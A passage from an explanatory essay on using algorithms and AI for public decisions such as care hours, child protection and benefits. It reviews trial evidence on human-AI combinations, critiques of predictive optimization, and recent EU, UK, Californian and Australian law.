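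Elsewhere, overrides have made disparities worse. Green cites evidence that American judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. This can happen even if each override seems reasonable. Suppose the council's software gives 200 applicants six hours each, and 100 of them have a relative who is good at arguing with officials. If the officer adds two hours for 30 applicants in that group and for 10 in the other, the averages become 6.6 and 6.2 hours. Every extra hour may meet a real need, but others with equal needs and no advocate don't get extra hours. The officer would not see this from any single file, so somebody has to compare overrides across groups.

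### A field experiment in Colorado

The best evidence on what happens to people when staff receive a score comes from a randomised trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five child protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years, while for the rest they had the same records but no score.

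The score summarised the family's history and did not include the new allegation. So a child with no history could get a low score even if the caller described sexual abuse, which the law required the team to investigate. The team read out the allegation, looked up the score and then talked until everyone agreed.

Workers wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it. Seeing the score changed which families they investigated, but they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with visible scores later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that can indicate abuse or neglect. Among the children they did investigate, workers found injuries in about 11 per cent of cases when they had the score, compared with 6 per cent when they did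 not.

Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group, which just meets the standard ($p = 0.046$). Grimon and Mills chose the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six were lower in the group with scores, and other methods of combining them gave similar results.

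Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped even workers who did not follow it because it saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time for the current allegation. Consistent with this, when a team had the score, its notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and what was new or urgent. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The trial cannot rule out that any reminder to think about family history would have worked as well as the score.

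Workers may also have considered who would benefit from a visit, which the score did not predict. Investigators had already visited 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so another visit to those children might have added little.

No group in the trial made decisions by the score alone, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the score. The teams' results were slightly better than this estimate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that the score helped the workers than that the workers improved on the score. The findings on race are also uncertain. Teams with scores investigated low-risk Black children much less often than teams without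 scores did, but the whole trial included only 170 Black children.

### When the combination does worse

Most experiments are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 of them. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, using

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of the combination} - \text{average of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

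The result was −0.23, so adding the weaker of the two, human or AI, usually made performance worse. Combining them helped where people alone were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, a problem also found with older AI.

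The two findings are compatible, as these invented scores out of 100 show.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Change from person alone | Change from the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is better | 70 | 90 | 82 | +12 | −8 |
| Person is better | 80 | 75 | 84 | +4 | +4 |

In the first row, the person corrects 2 of the AI's 10 mistakes but changes 10 of its right answers to wrong ones. In the second, the person corrects 7 of her own 20 mistakes by following the AI's advice, but it leads her to a wrong answer in 3 cases where she was right. People who are better at the task may also be better at judging when to take the AI's advice.

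A manager who compares staff only with their own earlier performance would approve of both arrangements. She would need to test the AI alone to find out that the person in the first row was making its results worse.

The 2026 figures have several limitations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments. The analysis excluded studies without peer review, so it may not cover the newest models. It also cannot show whether people lose their skills after years of working with AI.

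The bigger difficulty for the council is that these experiments, like the older comparisons of experts with formulas, cover only tasks whose results researchers could score. They therefore cannot show whether an officer, a language model or the two together would best balance Mrs Pryce's safety against her privacy.

### Responsibility without control

Green also objects that a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. The agency and the company that sold the software can both say that a person makes every final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a junior employee.

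Suppose the officer with five minutes per file approves the four hours, and Mrs Pryce falls on a morning when nobody visits. The council holds the officer responsible because her name is on the decision, but she did not choose past hours as the target variable, set the weights or decide how many files to review in a day. The council may also have made it easier for her to agree with the software by requiring a written justification only when she overrides it.

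A right to ask for human review afterwards has a similar weakness. Green points out that it relies on people to object after a decision has already harmed them, and many do not know that they can. Mrs Pryce, who tells every official that she manages perfectly well, is unlikely to appeal.

Green would put the main check before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the choice in public, show evidence that its staff could oversee the software as planned, and win democratic approval. This puts the responsibility on the people who control the design. The agency could get some of this evidence from a trial like the one in Colorado, which hid the score in some cases and compared the results. Green accepts that reviewers can catch errors, and cites the Allegheny study, in which staff overrode many of them.

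### Designs with some support

One option is for the reviewer to reach a view before seeing the system's output. This is sensible and easy to do, but the evidence for it is indirect. In Allegheny, caseworkers wrote their recommendation before running the tool, which may explain why wrong scores misled them so little. But nobody tested whether the order mattered, and supervisors saw the score before making the final decision. In Colorado, teams saw the score before their discussion and still made better choices.

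The software could also abstain when a case is uncertain. Allegheny's tool showed no score for 7.5 per cent of reports because it had too little information about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a method for medical diagnosis that divides cases between software and doctors and was more accurate than either alone. But abstaining helps only when the software can detect the uncertainty. Mrs Pryce's form is complete and looks ordinary, so nothing in it would cause the software to pass her case to anyone.

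Dividing the work between people and AI has the most support. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combining them worked better when they handled different parts of a task, although this finding was exploratory and other features of those experiments may explain it. The Colorado trial fits this pattern, since the score covered the family's past and the workers concentrated on the present. The agency had limited the tool's information partly to remind workers that their own knowledge mattered.

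The council could copy this by having software summarise Mrs Pryce's records while an assessor visits her and decides on her care. If it wanted software to handle routine renewals, it could keep experienced assessors for cases that the form describes badly. People would need a way to refer those cases, because the form does not show what it leaves out. The assessor might refer Mrs Pryce's case after noticing that her answers do not fit her bruises, or her daughter might ring to say that the neighbour has moved.

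## Where such systems should and should not be used

Some writers would keep decisions like Mrs Pryce's away from machines, however good the machines become. Others think that leaving such decisions entirely to people does more harm.

### Weizenbaum and Binns

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements into questions. He was shocked that some psychiatrists saw the program as a step towards automatic therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, had asked him what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question itself obscene.

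He objected most to replacing people in work that involves respect, understanding and love. He also urged great caution about uses with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. He separately argued in the book that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knows how to make computers wise. Better technology might one day overcome that objection, but not the one about respect, which does not depend on what the machine can do.

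It is hard to say which tasks the argument about respect covers. A parent who may lose a child surely has a claim to be heard by someone who understands what that means. Mrs Pryce probably doesn't need understanding from whoever orders her grab rail, and would rather have it on Friday than wait until March for a sympathetic visit first.

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, gives a different reason in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He is concerned with individual justice, the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier ones. A trained model works by generalizing from earlier cases, so Binns concludes that only human judgement can provide individual justice. Frederick Schauer would reply that assessors generalize too. But an assessor can also decide that a fact matters, such as the death of Mrs Pryce's sister, even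 if it has never mattered before. A language model might do the same if someone had recorded the death in the notes it read, which makes Binns's distinction between people and models less clear.

Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with other kinds of justice, such as treating similar people alike. His argument therefore gives the council a reason to have a human decide, but other considerations may outweigh it.

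### Seven objections to predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a narrower case. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. The definition excludes hand-written rules and models that copy officials' past judgements. It would cover a model a council used to rank applicants by their predicted risk of falling, but not one trained on the hours of care that officials awarded in the past.

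They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developers can answer seven objections:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring will not keep her.
- The target variable differs from the construct, as arrests differ from crimes.
- The training data rarely match the place of use. One model learned that patients with asthma were unlikely to return to hospital, because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment.
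- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately.
- Error rates differ between groups in ways that engineers cannot remove, because some measures of fairness conflict.
- A proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save.
- People change their behaviour to suit the system. A proposal to allocate donor kidneys by predicted years of life gained would have given patients a reason to neglect their own kidneys.

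To test these objections, Wang and colleagues went through 387 news reports, papers, competition pages and other documents and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization. They chose eight that were still in use, well documented, widespread and important in people's lives. These included COMPAS, the Allegheny child protection tool, HireVue's hiring software and a Facebook system for predicting suicide. For each system, they looked for published evidence on each of the seven objections and sometimes added their own analysis.

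Wang and colleagues found some support for all 56, but concrete evidence about the system itself for only 22. The evidence for the other 34 was partial or circumstantial, such as research on a similar product. They found concrete evidence for six objections each to COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, but for none to Velogica, which assesses applicants for life insurance. They attribute the gaps in evidence to secretive companies and a lack of research, which is plausible, since researchers have studied COMPAS far more than Velogica.

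The exercise shows that the same weaknesses recur, but not how much harm each one does or whether the process the software replaced was any better. The paper allows for this by accepting that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. It also requires more justification from public bodies than from private firms, and more when people have no other provider, when the consequences are severe, or when the system imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity. A travel agency that predicts who would like a holiday would therefore need little justification.

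In practice, Wang and colleagues mainly want to shift the burden of proof. At present, campaigners have to show that a system does harm. They would instead make developers and the organisations that use their systems answer 27 questions before starting. That seems right for a council, because it can run a trial and read its own records and Mrs Pryce can't.

### The cost of refusing the software

If a council rejects the software, it keeps its existing way of making decisions, with whatever faults that has. Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, makes this point in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019). Using the New York bail research, he argues that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, a bias the algorithm did not have. The judges tended to release high-risk defendants accused of minor offences and to jail low-risk defendants accused of serious ones.

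Sunstein, Jon Kleinberg and two co-authors argued in 2018 that software can also make discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can change one fact about an applicant, run the model again and see whether the result changes. Nobody can do this with a judge, who may not know why she decided as she did.

In 2015, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed that many policy decisions need only a good prediction. Their example was deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on the chance of rain but doesn't affect it. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across a real policy problem of this kind. Decisions about people usually affect the outcome being predicted. For example, a higher bail payment can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

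The council could also use a simple formula instead of a person's hunch or a trained model. Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple formulas that staff could work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. A published formula would provide much of the consistency Sunstein wants, and Mrs Pryce could check the arithmetic.

Sunstein's argument is convincing for bail in New York, where the law specified what judges had to predict. It is weaker for deciding Mrs Pryce's hours, because there is no agreed answer to measure an assessor's bias against.

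### Four questions

These arguments depend on different features of a decision. A council can look for them by asking four questions before it automates anything:

- Is there an agreed outcome? People on both sides of the decision should accept the same test of a right answer, and somebody should be able to carry it out.
- Can people see errors and reverse them? An appeal helps only if the applicant can tell that something went wrong and the council can still put it right.
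- Can the person add facts? It is not enough to provide a box for comments if nothing in the box can change the result.
- Who bears the error? A mistake that costs the council £50 differs from one that leaves Mrs Pryce on the bathroom floor.

Whether people agree on what a good decision is should count most in deciding whether to use such a system. A council can improve its records, appeals and compensation, but engineering cannot make people agree. Elected politicians can settle the matter for practical purposes by adopting a rule, which software can then apply. The politicians should then defend the rule, and nobody should present it as a measurement of need.

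The table applies the questions to five tasks.

| Task | Agreed outcome? | Errors visible and reversible? | Can the person add facts? | Who bears the error? | Role for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a form | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes, by sending what is missing | The applicant, through a short delay | Do the whole task |
| Ordering a waiting list | Only under a published rule | Partly | Only if staff can record changes | Whoever ends up too low | Apply the rule |
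| Setting care hours | No | Seldom | Yes, in conversation | The applicant | Gather and check facts |
| Removing a child | Only in extreme cases | Seldom, and never fully | Yes, at a hearing | The child and the family | Summarise records at most |
| Granting a benefit and referring the rest | Yes, if the law sets exact conditions | Mostly | Yes, before any refusal | Mainly the public | Grant but never refuse |

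Software can check whether an applicant for care has signed the form and whether her figures add up. But if it also closes incomplete applications, a woman who left a box blank because her hands hurt will lose her care. The software should ask for the missing answer and pass the case to a person if none arrives.

**Ordering a waiting list.** A list needs some order, and a computer will apply "longest wait first" or "people discharged from hospital first" more reliably than a clerk. Ranking people by a predicted score is harder to defend, because they cannot see why they are in 40th place. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues suggest using statistics to draw up categories that people can understand. If the council's records show that people with two falls in a year are at much greater risk, it can publish "two falls in a year" as a priority category. Mrs Pryce would then know she belongs in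 it. Staff should also regularly ring a few people near the bottom of the list, since errors there otherwise go unnoticed until somebody is hurt.

**Setting care hours** is poorly suited to these systems on nearly every question. People disagree about the aims, and the harm from too few hours may look like ordinary old age. Mrs Pryce can add facts only if someone gets her talking. Software could still flag contradictions between her answers and her hospital record, or an office where assessors give half as many hours as those in another. Australia's home-care algorithm does almost the reverse, since people enter the facts and the algorithm fixes the result.

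**Removing a child.** Almost everyone agrees that a child in immediate danger should leave home, but they disagree about how much neglect justifies breaking up a family. Wrongful removals are also harder to detect than wrongful decisions to leave a child at home. If a father injures a child whom officials left with him, there will probably be an inquiry, but nobody can observe the childhood that a removed child would have had at home. An agency that learned only from visible mistakes would gradually remove too many children. Even if a court later returns a child, it cannot undo the years of separation. Weizenbaum's objection is also strongest here. The Colorado trial supports giving workers a score when they decide whom to investigate, which is a much smaller decision than removal.

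**Granting a benefit.** Suppose the law gives a heating payment to everyone over 80 whose income is below a fixed amount. An officer can settle any case correctly, at a cost of £40. Paying someone who is not eligible costs £1,000, and the council regards a wrongful refusal as ten times as bad. If $p$ is the probability that an applicant is eligible, software should grant the payment without an officer when

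$$(1-p) \times 1{,}000 < 40, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.96$$

and should refuse it without an officer only when

$$p \times 10{,}000 < 40, \quad \text{so} \quad p < 0.004$$

The software can therefore grant an application at 96 per cent confidence but would need 99.6 per cent to refuse one. Leaving all refusals to people is a simple rule that comes close to this. It also gives officers more time for each application they handle. If software granted 700 of 1,000 applications, officers who used to spend half an hour on each could spend an hour and 40 minutes on each of the remaining 300.

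Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, recommend a similar rule for Australia. They would generally forbid automating discretion, except where exercising it clearly and unambiguously benefits the person.

The rule has some gaps. It works best for benefits that people either get or don't, because giving Mrs Pryce four hours of care when she should have six is both a grant and a refusal. If the budget is fixed, each automatic grant leaves less for people still waiting for an officer, often those with irregular work or missing papers. And if the council demands the money back two years later, as governments often do, the applicant pays for the council's mistake instead of the public.

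Errors also occur in well-specified benefits. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the system that calculates Australia's age pension. The audit estimated underpayments of A\$1.33 billion and overpayments of A\$3.67 billion over three years. But the auditors could estimate those sums only because the law defines the correct pension, whereas it does not define the correct number of hours of care.

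### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

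The word "solely" left an obvious loophole, since an employee could approve whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The court held that producing the score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling fits the evidence that reviewers often accept the software's output.

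The right to give a point of view corresponds to the question about adding facts. But Article 22 does not distinguish between decisions that have an agreed answer and those that don't. It can cover a fully automated tax bill, but not a care decision where an officer gives real thought to the software's figure, even if that thinking is mistaken. A government can also pass a law authorising automation, whether or not people agree on what a right answer would be.

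Mrs Pryce would depend on British law, which is now looser. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions if people can learn about them, respond, get human intervention and contest the result. It keeps stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the many health records in her application.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI by area of use. It treats AI as high-risk when public bodies use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, and when employers use it to choose staff. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Two of their duties directly concern specification. They must state what they assume their data measure, and document what they designed the system to optimize. A developer who used medical costs to represent illness would have to write that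 down. However, these documents are mainly for regulators, and documenting a contested aim does not resolve the disagreement about it.

The Act exempts some systems that only do a narrow procedural task, such as checking a form. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore not cover Robodebt's averaging, a human-written calculation that did great harm, or a points formula that a council wrote itself.

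Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### California's law on firing

From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone, under a law the governor signed on 30 September 2026 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on a system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer cannot use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the worker in writing and describe the worker's data on request. Each violation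 carries a civil penalty of \$500.

In an example from the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer cannot use the output to punish her. The law works well here because her file contains the fact the reviewer needs.

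Human review works less well when the system measures the wrong thing, because the reviewer may check the output against the same data that produced it. If a warehouse scores its staff by parcels per hour, a reviewer can confirm that someone packed fewer parcels without learning that she spent the time helping new colleagues. California's law lets employers consult witnesses and colleagues' reviews but does not require it. The law also doesn't define "primarily", and the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts that people will test the term in court.

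The law addresses who bears the error by focusing on punishment and dismissal. In 2025, the governor vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring and promotion. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* announced a new bill that would also have banned systems that use workers' personal information to predict what they will do. The final law bans only predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and acting against them for it. The original ban would have come close to the position of Wang and colleagues.

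Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 774,000 people with permanent disabilities. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow the growth in the scheme's cost. The bill let computers make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, this meant that a program could exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind.

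This wording follows the specification problem more closely than that of any of the other laws, but the bill used it to permit automation. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly permitted automating discretionary decisions, although by 2024 Australian statutes already had 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions. They contrast discretionary decisions with a benefit that depends only on whether someone's name is in a database of citizens, which a computer can check at least as well as a clerk. Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sacher made the same distinction in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (2026). They wrote that evaluative decisions are more dangerous to automate because they have no single right answer, and warned that the bill also removed the usual internal review of automated decisions. Instead, the head of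 the agency could intervene when he or she saw fit.

The government described its plans more modestly. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) mentions administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. If the agency wants to automate only these tasks, it has little need for a power to exercise discretion. In July the government added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, which gives people time to read about a system but not to test it. It also added an independent review of the changes, to be held in 2029.

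*Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the last amendments, lists nothing further on automation. The bill became law on 20 August 2026, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force.

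A lot will depend on which decisions the agency automates. From January 2028, a standardised assessment of what people can do will determine who gets into the scheme. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), the government expects its new eligibility rules to help reduce the number of participants to about 600,000 by 2030. If the scheme wrongly excludes someone, that person would bear nearly all of the harm.

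Other Australian proposals take the opposite approach. By July 2026 the Senate had passed a separate bill requiring the home-care tool to support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not. The Attorney-General is also drafting general rules for automated decisions by federal agencies.

From 10 December 2026, Australian government agencies and larger companies must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their software uses to make significant decisions about people. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) explains that this duty can apply even when the software only gives a score or recommendation to an employee, who then makes the decision. But the policy need not name the target variable. If Mrs Pryce lived in Melbourne, she could find out that the software used her answers about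 falls and washing, but not what it used to represent her need for care.
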